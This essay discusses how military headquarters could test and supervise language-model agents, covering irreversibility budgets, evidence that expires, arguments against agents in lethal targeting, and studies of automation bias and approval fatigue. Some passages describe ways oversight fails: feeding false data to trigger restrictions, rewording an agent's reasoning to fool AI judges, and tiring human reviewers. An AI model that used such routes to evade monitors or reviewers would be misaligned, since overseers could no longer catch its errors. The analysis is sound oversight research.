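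The recovery at the end is a larger problem. At minute 33 the irreversibility measure is the lowest of the six, at 0.71, which means that the drone has used 5.0 × 0.29 = 1.45 of its budget. No tool call has a negative score, so the total can't fall, and $n_4$ can't rise while the budget stays the same. An overall score of 0.86 at minute 45 requires

$$1 - \frac{I_C}{I_B} \geq 0.86$$

Either someone reset the total to 0.70 or less, or someone more than doubled the budget, to at least about 10.4 (1.45/0.14). Sahoo's appendix allows something like this, since its table of responsibilities includes commanders' power to "authorize budget replenishment". But Sahoo gives no formula for replenishment, and the scenario mentions only a routine checkpoint at which the commander verified the drones' states.

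Replenishing the budget would raise the score without making anything more reversible. The enemy would still have seen where the drones moved. A commander who reads 0.86 might think options had reopened, when somebody had only increased the budget. The dashboard could prevent this by showing the running total for the whole mission beside the remaining budget.

An enemy could also attack the score directly by feeding the system data that makes control look worse than it is, which triggers restrictions. Sahoo calls this denial of governance. His own scenario comes close to it: one false feed limited eight drones to reversible actions for about five minutes, which can matter to a force trying to cross a river. He suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges.

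Sahoo chose all the numbers in the scenario. He acknowledges that the measures still need to be calibrated by experiment, and that monitoring them might overload operators. The errors in the formulas are easy to fix, but it would be much harder to show that an agent that scores 0.9 in a trial is as much under control in a real operation.

### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Engineers usually handle that problem with an assurance case, which is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. For the river-crossing system, they might claim that it lists at least 95% of the enemy companies that could arrive in time. The evidence might be its answers to 200 questions in a January exercise. They would then have to argue that the January results still predict how the system will perform on a night in March, when it has new memories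 and an extra map service.

Richard and colleagues argue that agents do most harm to the argument linking test results to claims about a system. Even when the claims are clear and the tests well run, the results can be weak evidence about the system in use. In their August 2026 study, they screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then examined each practice and identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test.

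Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken eight assumptions that testers make. Testers assume that they can specify in advance what the system might do, what inputs it will receive, and which tools and databases it will connect to. They treat repeated trials as samples from one stable process, expect a result to stay valid until someone declares a change, and take the system's objective as fixed. They expect a component to behave in the assembled system much as it did alone. They also rely on a human operator who understands the system well enough, and has enough time and authority, to stop it.

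The assumption about inputs can fail when a system changes its own inputs in response to the condition being tested. For example, testers might run half their trials of the river-crossing system in simulated rain to find out whether rain makes it less accurate. If the system uses drone imagery in the dry trials but switches to radar in the wet ones, and accuracy drops by ten points, the testers can't tell how much of the drop came from the rain and how much from the radar.

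### Why the same test gives different answers

Language models can give different outputs to the same input, even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. In an agent, each output feeds the next step, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. If each of the river-crossing system's twelve choices had a 95% chance of matching the previous run, independently of the others, all twelve would match only about 54% of the time. In practice, the choices are linked, and once two runs differ, they tend to become more different with each step.

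Richard and colleagues imagine two staffs who give a planning system the same problem and get different options, though neither staff has made a mistake. An expert can judge each plan on its merits, but testers judging the system have to measure how widely its plans vary, because two headquarters that need to coordinate may be working from different plans. The basic method is to run one task many times with the same model, tools, settings and starting memory. The spread of results gives a baseline, and only a change larger than that spread counts as evidence that the system has drifted.

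Errors within a run are also linked. If the system picks a stale track database for its second subtask, the travel times, the ranking and the options will all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose testers mark $m$ choices in each run, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same run. A standard result in statistics is that the variance of their estimated error rate grows, compared with independent errors, by a factor of

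$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

A hundred runs with twelve choices each give 1,200 marks. If the correlation between marks in the same run, $\rho$, is 0.5, the variance of the average is 6.5 times what it would be for independent marks, so the 1,200 marks carry about as much information as 185 independent ones. With an error rate of 2%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point instead of 0.4. Testers who ignored the correlation would still get roughly the right average, but they would greatly overestimate its precision.

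The runs may depend on one another. If the system keeps its memory, the second run starts with the conclusions of the first. Testers can restore the same memory before every run, but then they learn only how much the results vary when the system starts with that memory. The headquarters will use a system with several more weeks of memory.

### Ten narrower claims

According to Richard and colleagues, the documented testing methods cannot support broad claims about how an agentic system behaves as a whole. They propose ten narrower claims for which testers could gather evidence as the methods mature. The table lists these claims in plain terms.

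| Claim | Possible evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system suits one bounded role and setting | Scenarios sampled from declared conditions, as for self-driving cars | An enemy need not keep to the declared conditions |
| Testers can spot a bad trajectory behind an acceptable answer | Grading each step | Grading by people is slow, and AI graders are unreliable |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Rules that block forbidden tool calls | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule a program can check |
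| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Repeated runs and monitoring in service | A baseline that updates itself can absorb slow change |
| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it is drift | Replaying recorded runs and altering single memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach every place a wrong belief has spread, in time | Tracing which summaries and actions relied on the belief | Harm can occur before the last copy changes |
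| Tests of the parts say something reliable about the whole | Trials of the whole system in different arrangements | Each added agent multiplies the combinations |
| Testers can examine the messages between agents | Distorting messages and watching what changes | Agents write the messages as they go |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Planting known faults at each handover | A well-formed but false message passes most checks |
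| Testers can detect new behaviour in a group of agents | Monitoring the group for signs of drift | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Tests of the river-crossing system might support claims about its use on one stretch of river, with four named sources and a memory that staff clear at each change of watch. Testers could report how often the system omits a company under those conditions. An officer who asked it about a bridge in the next valley would need to know that the tests did not cover that use.

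Blocking rules look the most useful for a headquarters, because a checker stops a forbidden tool call regardless of what led the model to make it. Developers can also write a behavioural contract, a weaker safeguard that requires an agent to follow a rule with at least a stated probability. An agent that handles 500 requests a day and follows a rule in 99% of them would break it about five times a day.

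Grading trajectories is less reliable. People can't read every step of every run, so developers use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues report that no judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert labels, and that rewording the grading instructions can change a verdict even if the meaning stays the same. In another study they cite, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to sort runs for human attention, but would not certify a system based on the judges' verdicts.

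The assembled system needs its own tests, because components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In a 2024 experiment, an attacker got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time using either of two models alone, and 43% of the time using both. The attacker chose the combination, so the figure doesn't apply to an orchestrator in a headquarters. The result is still a reason for testers to attack the assembled system as well as each agent, and to test again whenever someone adds an agent.

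### Evidence with an expiry date

A test result normally remains valid until engineers release a new version of the software, but an agent's memory changes between releases. Freezing the memory would keep the January trial results valid, but the officer on the next watch would lose the up-to-date picture of the situation that the system was bought to maintain.

Richard and colleagues look to other industries for compromises. One option is to keep a frozen copy of the system from certification, give it a sample of live questions, and compare its answers with those of the working copy. If the frozen copy lists a tank company at the orchard and the working copy leaves it out, the working copy may have learned that the tanks moved, or it may have stored a false inference. The comparison makes the difference visible, but a person has to find out which explanation is right. The American regulator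 of medical devices offers another option, letting manufacturers agree in advance on a limited range of changes. Aviation and nuclear power offer models for a third, under which a measured change in behaviour reopens the approval.

Under all these schemes, commanders repeatedly decide whether to field a system. Richard and colleagues would specify when each piece of evidence expires and assign responsibility for every remaining uncertainty. At the river crossing, approval might lapse when someone connects a new map service, or when the working copy and the frozen one give different answers to more than an agreed share of questions. The Pentagon's policy of fielding new models within 30 days of release would make such lapses frequent.

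Neither these remedies nor the diagnosis has been tested. Richard and colleagues drew the diagnosis from public documents and ran no experiments, and many of the remedies exist only in preprints. The researchers also interviewed about a dozen experts found through personal contacts, but they may still have missed informal practices that already fill some of the gaps.

They also did not assess human supervision, which is the last of their eight assumptions but is not covered by any of the ten claims. Assessing it requires experiments with people, which were outside the practices they reviewed. It also requires a measured baseline for the system, because without one nobody can tell whether an officer trusts the system too much. The omission matters a great deal for this view of delegation, because the Brazilian gate, Sahoo's dashboard and the rules on expiry all depend on a person noticing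 something and acting.

### The people who do the testing

Official guidance on testing AI has grown, though little of it fits agents well. Richard and colleagues quote the UK Ministry of Defence, which in 2026 described testing and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence to understand and improve systems and to assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. On behaviour that nobody can trace to a single component, they cite an April 2024 framework from the Pentagon's AI office for testing AI once it is part of a larger system. They also cite a 2025 document from the Pentagon's research and engineering office when they observe that monitoring of incoming data is currently more mature than monitoring of what an agent does. A British government paper on advanced AI in general, also from 2025, supports their description of testing as largely ad hoc.

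American rules for testing weapons are under revision too. In December 2025 GAO, Congress's auditor, made 13 recommendations, such as involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and seeking continuing input from users. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The recommendations are not specific to AI, but repeated rounds of testing would suit a system that changes after it enters service.

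Meanwhile the Pentagon has shrunk the office that would check the results. This independent office, run by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. The armed services have their own test teams, but this office oversees the major programmes. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and to end contractor support within seven days. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

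GAO's count of authorised posts shows a steeper fall. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the order cut civilian posts from 126 to 30, and that the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Even with the shorter list, there were nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about two. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing.

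GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast route for new weapons, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires. An orchestrator bought that way might reach a headquarters without the office examining it. GAO identified a risk but did not report any case of an undetected fault reaching troops.

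Hegseth defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That trade makes sense for a drone, because the troops who receive it will soon find out whether it works. It makes less sense for software that can leave out a tank company and still return a list that looks complete, because the officers who use it may have no way to discover the fault. Delegation within measured limits depends on somebody continuing to look for such faults.

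Outsiders can now see less of what the testers find. In August 2026, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) described a letter in which two members of Congress demanded to know why the office's annual reports had been removed from its public website, where the law requires it to publish them. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The reports are still online for anyone with a Pentagon access card, but researchers who work from public documents, as Richard and colleagues did, generally don't have one.

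## The case against language-model agents in lethal decisions

Some critics think no test result could justify certain uses of language-model agents. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (April 2026), Jovana Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that some of these agents take over so much of the reasoning behind a strike that human judgement no longer does what people want it to do. Her paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiments.

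Her conclusion covers only military agents in which a language model interprets the goal, plans the work and draws on a changing memory. It applies to them only in lethal contexts, particularly data fusion (combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture) and battle management (directing sensors, forces and weapons during a fight). She concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use these agents there "under current and foreseeable conditions", which leaves open whether they ever could. She also assumes that ethical use requires context-appropriate human judgement and control.

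Whether a context is lethal depends on what people do with an answer. Suppose the officer at the river crossing asks the agent for a list of enemy tank positions in order to avoid them, and an hour later an artillery cell picks targets from the same list. Davidovic's argument covers the artillery cell's use of the list but not the officer's, although the agent did the same work for both. A headquarters that accepted her conclusion would have to control where the list went.

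### The argument step by step

Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Initiative, interpretation, goal-directed behaviour and dynamic memory make language-model agents useful for data fusion and battle management.
2. The same features move judgement from people to the system.
3. Proposals for governing military AI require context-appropriate human judgement and control.
4. At the very least, a person's judgement must therefore be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
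5. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why a force strikes one target and not another.

If an agent does the fusion, she concludes, the requirement isn't met.

Davidovic starts her explanation of why such agents are attractive with Lattice, command software made by the defence company Anduril. Lattice merges feeds from thousands of sensors, though she knows of no public evidence that a language model runs it. Older systems of this kind were fixed pipelines, so a commander couldn't tell the software halfway through an operation to look for something new.

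With an agent, the commander can say that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent searches all the sensor data, though nobody has programmed a rule for finding hostages. It finds that three cameras picked up a little blue consistent with the hostage's clothing, and gives a probable answer with its reasons. To reach that answer, it has to decide that clothing colour is good evidence and that three faint sightings outweigh whatever the other sensors show. If the commander then orders a strike on the remaining trucks, those decisions may determine whether the hostage lives.

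The other features work in a similar way. The table uses her examples.

| Feature | What the agent can do | What a person may no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor when it isn't confident enough | When the evidence is sufficient, and when to consult someone |
| Interpretation | Reconcile a drone feed showing four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" | What an ambiguous report means |
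| Goal-directed behaviour | Turn "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals, and reorder them when a new radar track appears | What the order requires in practice |
| Dynamic memory | Recall that a similar radar pattern came before an ambush, and raise its estimate of the threat | Which past events should colour the reading of new ones |

Davidovic argues that "normative and epistemic authority" moves to the agent. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. Epistemic authority, as she uses the term, is the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices. An agent's memory also makes mistakes harder to identify, since an agent that treats two apparently identical trucks differently may have more information about one of them.

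### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

States have been negotiating a draft text on lethal autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. The December 2025 version calls for context-appropriate human judgement and control so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. That law includes the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take precautions in an attack.

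Negotiators agree more on the phrase than on what it requires. Davidovic reports growing acceptance that human judgement can take various forms and can come before anyone deploys the weapon. Some people want this judgement because they think it makes weapons safer, while others want a person to be responsible for the outcome, or care about human dignity or the stability of institutions. She therefore sets a modest minimum that doesn't depend on any one of these reasons, which is that a person's judgement should be among the first things we mention when someone asks in ordinary language why a strike happened.

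This step has a gap, because the draft concerns autonomous weapons. If an agent picks out a truck and a pilot fires an ordinary missile at it, no autonomous weapon is involved. SIPRI (2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute, treats the place of AI decision support in international policy discussions as unresolved. The reasons for the requirement seem to apply here too, since anyone who wants a person to be responsible for a strike should also want a person to be responsible for finding the target. But this extends the draft on moral grounds, and states have not agreed to it as a rule.

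Existing law gives the extension some support. In *Deciding under algorithms*, Geairon (2026) argues that decision-support systems leave the rules on attacks as they are but change how forces assess foreseeable harm. For example, a commander must anticipate harm to a water supply, which is harder if the software omits the pumping station from the map.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Supporters of wide delegation point out that human analysts also interpret reports before a commander sees anything. A strike that relies on these analysts can still meet Davidovic's minimum. If an analyst decides that the patch of blue is the hostage's jacket, a person's judgement still explains the strike, even though it isn't the commander's, and an inquiry can ask the analyst why they made that decision.

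Real staffs can fall short of this picture, though. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* observes that the law of war assumes an idealised human decision-maker who stays sufficiently aware of what the technology produces. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the reliance on quantification in targeting back to the Vietnam War. It warns that too much trust in computer models could displace the judgement needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. On that account, part of the problem is decades older than language models and would remain if armed forces gave up these agents.

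Older software is a harder case for Davidovic. A program that hides low-confidence radar returns also determines what the commander sees. She can answer that people set the program's goals and thresholds beforehand, so its behaviour can eventually be traced to someone's choice. That answer works less well for image recognition, because nobody chose the internal rules it uses to tell a missile launcher from a lorry. Davidovic accepts that all deep learning is opaque, yet thinks human judgement can reduce the risks of object recognition in targeting. A false label of "launcher" can be as decisive as an agent's summary, so the difference between image recognition and agents can't be their influence over the outcome.

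A better dividing line is what a person can check. An analyst can look at the picture and see whether the label is right, because someone had already decided that the software should look for launchers. When an agent finds the hostage's truck, it has also decided what to look for, and an analyst would have to repeat much of the search to learn what it passed over. The difference is one of degree. An agent that may use only four named sources, and must display every image it relied on, is easier to check than one that can search hundreds of feeds freely, so the argument is much stronger against the second agent.

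Davidovic also overstates how much initiative an agent must have. She says a language model would have to interpret even explicit rules for when to consult a person. But ordinary software outside the model can block a tool call until someone approves it, as in Sahoo's framework, and she later recommends including parts that no language model interprets. Such a block controls only the agent's actions, so it could stop the agent from redirecting a drone but not from deciding that the blue patch was a jacket.

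### Judgement before deployment, during use and at the end

The first objection she considers is that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent, and that governance proposals increasingly accept judgement before deployment. She agrees that a person needn't make every decision, but replies that an agent that sets its own smaller goals, and revises them as its memory changes, can end up too far from anyone's intention. Neither the developer's plan nor the commander's order would then explain why it chose a particular truck.

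That argument is convincing for an agent whose memory and tools keep changing, because the testers examined a different system from the one in use. It is less convincing where people set tight limits in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military* would allow predictable autonomous weapons that attack objects, provided that states restricted their targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and kept them away from civilians. A person who sets those limits has judged which targets would be acceptable, even though they haven't picked the specific target.

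A commander could similarly restrict a fusion agent to looking for tank columns on one road for two hours. The commander's judgement would then explain much of any strike that followed. But the agent could no longer handle the hostage question, and it is attractive because it is flexible enough to handle such questions.

Another possible answer is for people to supervise the system during use. Davidovic takes this seriously but doubts that anyone could follow so many decisions in real time without another AI system to interpret them. A person might then supervise a monitoring agent that supervises the fusion agent. That person would judge whether the monitoring agent worked properly rather than whether the truck held a hostage, and would need different training. Davidovic leaves open whether this would be enough.

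The remaining objection to this case is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. One critic of these agents compares the commander to a prosecutor who gets evidence from a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. We would explain the error by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

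The analogy shows that whoever selects the evidence can matter more than whoever makes the decision, but it doesn't show that selection by a machine is worse, since the police officer is human. A defender of the final decision can add that a prosecutor may open the case file, just as a commander may ask to see the three camera images and judge the blue patches directly. Davidovic's side can reasonably reply that the commander won't know to ask for a fourth image, from another truck, that the agent discarded.

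Much depends on how large a part human judgement must play. Her minimum standard requires it to be a *key* part of the explanation, but her reply to this objection requires it to be at least *a* part. A commander who studies the images, weighs the danger to the hostage and orders the strike meets the weaker standard. Under the stronger one, the agent's selection of data may still explain more than the commander's decision. But an event can have more than one key explanation, so the agent's influence doesn't by itself make the commander's judgement worthless. She has shown that a human decision isn't sufficient merely because it comes last. Experiments could partly answer whether the human decision has any effect in a given headquarters.

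### Why she doesn't propose a ban

Davidovic considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. She says that many industries already use language-model agents to combine data, and that armed forces use them in some forms too. She leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world, but thinks the answer might still affect how states regulate the agents.

Widespread use doesn't by itself rule out a ban, since states banned chemical weapons after armies had used them on a large scale. A ban on software would be harder to enforce, however. Inspectors can look for stocks of a chemical, but an agent that picks out trucks may run on the same model as one that writes supply reports.

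She prefers four steps that states could take now:

- Stop relying on human judgement as a central safeguard in places where it can't have an effect.
- Develop new tests, including attacks by a red team, trials in real conditions and trials of people working with agents.
- Require strong oversight, with guardrails and some orchestration that no language model interprets.
- Where human judgement remains part of the solution, limit how far it may be from the outcome, according to why people want it there.

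These steps bring her close to the engineers who favour tested limits, although she denies that such limits would make these uses justifiable today. She proposes the steps in case armed forces go ahead anyway. She fears that a nominal human sign-off, which she calls "window-dressing", would draw attention away from safeguards that might work.

### The broader case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues object to a different feature, the ability to write and run new code beyond limits that people have set. They argue that nobody should develop such "fully autonomous" agents, for civilian or military use. They collected claims about AI agents from product material, industry surveys and news reports, sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, and considered how each changes as people give up control. They conclude that safety, security and privacy risks rise. Developers who control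 which code an agent can reach can block some dangers in advance, but an agent that writes its own code can create routes to harm that they didn't foresee.

They reply to people who want full autonomy as a way to study human intelligence, offset human error, or reach artificial general intelligence, which its supporters hope would help with problems such as hunger. They argue that people should always keep some control, even over a system that advanced. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although their own analysis lists benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, that can grow as agents become more autonomous. The analysis is a qualitative review, so it can't show how quickly the risks rise or whether they rise most steeply at the last level of autonomy.

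The two arguments differ in which systems they rule out. Mitchell and colleagues would accept the level of an agent that uses only approved tools to find the hostage's truck, but Davidovic rejects such an agent for lethal use. A planning assistant that exceeds its limits by writing new code for a supply schedule would fail Mitchell and colleagues' test, but Davidovic's argument wouldn't cover it.

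Their military example supports her concern better than their own. They write that in 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. Those computers weren't writing new code, and people caught the mistake because they could consult separate sources. If one agent had already merged the warnings into a single confident summary, the officers might have had nothing to compare.

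### The Red Cross position

The ICRC accepts AI in military decision support provided it informs human decisions without replacing them. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, spoke to the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026, shortly after states failed to agree to start negotiating immediately on autonomous weapons. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, says no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control. According to El Balad's *الصليب الأحمر يحذر*, an Arabic news report of the speech, she isn't asking states to stop all military uses of AI. But she thinks human judgement is necessary in assessing every attack, even if a system could apply the law of war accurately.

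The ICRC would require a person to decide whether an attack was lawful, however well an agent scored in tests. Better scores might satisfy someone who wants human judgement only because it makes strikes safer. If an agent misidentified fewer trucks than human staff did, the safety argument would begin to favour the agent.

According to the earlier ICRC submission, the people who plan, order or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness from all the information reasonably available, of which the system's output is only one part. Someone who relies on that output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp". This risk grows under pressure because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

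The same submission describes benefits for civilians. Some forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. AI could also track where civilians are, recognise the emblems that protect hospitals, or help a commander choose a weapon that would do less damage around the target. The ICRC wants states to carry out legal reviews of decision-support systems that affect how forces use weapons.

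Other organisations ask for more. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until states meet several conditions, including keeping the speed and scale of military systems within what their users can mentally handle. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, wants rules to prevent AI systems from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. Like Davidovic's standard, such rules would depend on how much of a decision rests on the system, not just on whether a person approved it.

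She and the ICRC disagree about what to do when human judgement becomes difficult to exercise. The ICRC would preserve it and make the technology serve it, while she would stop relying on it wherever it has become ineffective. Yet their positions could lead to the same result in the hostage case. If nobody can examine the agent's evidence and compare it with other information before the strike, a commander who relies on the agent's answer can't make the legal judgement that the ICRC requires. The ICRC's standard would rule out the strike without a special ban on language-model agents.

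## Does approving the result amount to control?

Supporters of wide delegation, engineers who favour tested limits and the ICRC all rely on a person to approve or refuse something before forces act. Approval gives that person control only if they would notice a bad answer and could then stop it. To do this, they must understand what the system did, have time to examine it, have access to another source of information, and be free to refuse without penalty.

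Richard and colleagues draw similar conditions from research on how people supervise machines, and add that one person can supervise only a limited number of things at once. In the studies they cite, the time available was among the best predictors of how well people took over a remote system, often better than experience. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer must be able to change the plan, pause the system, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. If the system has already done something irreversible, its request for approval only notifies the reviewer.

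At the river crossing, some of these conditions may hold while others fail. An officer who receives three blocking positions at 05:40 can understand them and refuse them all. But the officer may not have time to ask a drone crew whether the tanks are still in the orchard, and nothing on the list indicates that this needs checking.

### When people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an officer might overlook a tank company that the system left off its list. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice they have good reason to trust.

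Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and the aircraft's features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

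Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Confidence in their own skill also mattered. People who had failed every practice round switched on an algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

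These percentages count both good and bad switches, so they measure how much people relied on advice and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much. The participants also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer at the river crossing sees the system's list first and may never form an independent view to compare with it.

Mary Cummings, whose 2004 work on automation bias Richard and colleagues cite, studied software for people who redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In a test of one decision aid, controllers showed signs of automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve their performance. In another experiment, on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure.

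Such reliance contributed to three deaths in Iraq in 2003, when missiles from the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Defaulting to the automated settings was established practice, so the organisation was partly responsible for the crews' reliance on the machine.

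*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a disaster with the opposite cause. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output in favour of their own mistaken judgement. A rule to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. The operators in both cases needed another source of evidence and enough time to use it.

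### How people supervise agents

Most evidence on the supervision of agents comes from programmers, who were early to use them at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent work.

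Many users took shortcuts when they reviewed results. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passed tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One said of the agent's intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Another user read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. The researchers consider the shortcuts necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read.

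A study of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that 40.2% of survey respondents let agents run with little active monitoring. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code, suggests that this becomes more common with experience. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

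Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That may be true, but an interruption doesn't prove that anyone was checking the work closely. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Among developers who build their own products on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude itself classified the data, and Anthropic couldn't see any human review that happened later.

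In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a direct test of whether approval catches errors. Users had approved 97% of requests to carry out single actions, which could reflect safe requests, careless users or both. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

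Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the commands they reviewed were clearly dangerous, whereas an incorrect speed for tanks in mud is not obviously wrong.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. People get used to approval prompts and begin to approve actions without scrutiny. An enemy could exploit this. The document also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

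### Whether trained officers do better

The best evidence on military reviewers comes from the aircraft task, which Kahn and colleagues gave to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and algorithm aversion, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but they call the findings limited and say they can't prove the cause.

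Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, in exchange for a small course credit. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it couldn't measure what happens in the seventh hour of a watch. The cadets were also identifying single aircraft, which is much easier to check than an answer built on twelve hidden choices. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

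A military staff may have some advantages over the programmers. Its officers have procedures for questioning a report, and they know that lives depend on the answer. But programmers can run code to see whether it fails, while officers can't test a plan in battle before approving it. Dhanorkar and colleagues also note that the developers they studied gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review. Because of these differences, we shouldn't apply the civilian percentages to a headquarters. Officers will probably also pay less attention as requests accumulate, since nothing in the cadet study suggests otherwise.

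Individual reviewers may also matter less than the rules they work under. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were likely wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If so, much of the control lay in setting those levels, before a reviewer saw any target.

### One reviewer and 120 answers

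Suppose one officer reviews 120 answers from the river-crossing system in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 240 seconds for each answer, or 20 seconds for each of its twelve choices. If each choice is wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 0.114$$

or about 14 of the 120. A reviewer who catches 70% of these lets about four through.

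The 70% catch rate is an assumption, and Anthropic's testers caught a far smaller share. The table shows how many flawed answers would get through in a shift at three error rates and three catch rates. Two of the catch rates come from Anthropic's test.

| Error rate for each choice | Flawed answers | Pass if the reviewer catches 70% | Pass at 13.6% | Pass at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
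| 1% | 13.6 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| 2% | 25.8 | 7.8 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Independence is a simplification, since one stale database could spoil the same choice in all 120 answers.

A more reliable system can make its reviewer less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more reliable system can still let fewer flawed answers through. With an error rate of 0.1% and a reviewer who catches only 5% of flawed answers, 1.4 pass, compared with 4.1 when the error rate is 1% and the reviewer is alert. In that case, though, the reviewer contributes almost none of the safety, because nearly all of it comes from the software.

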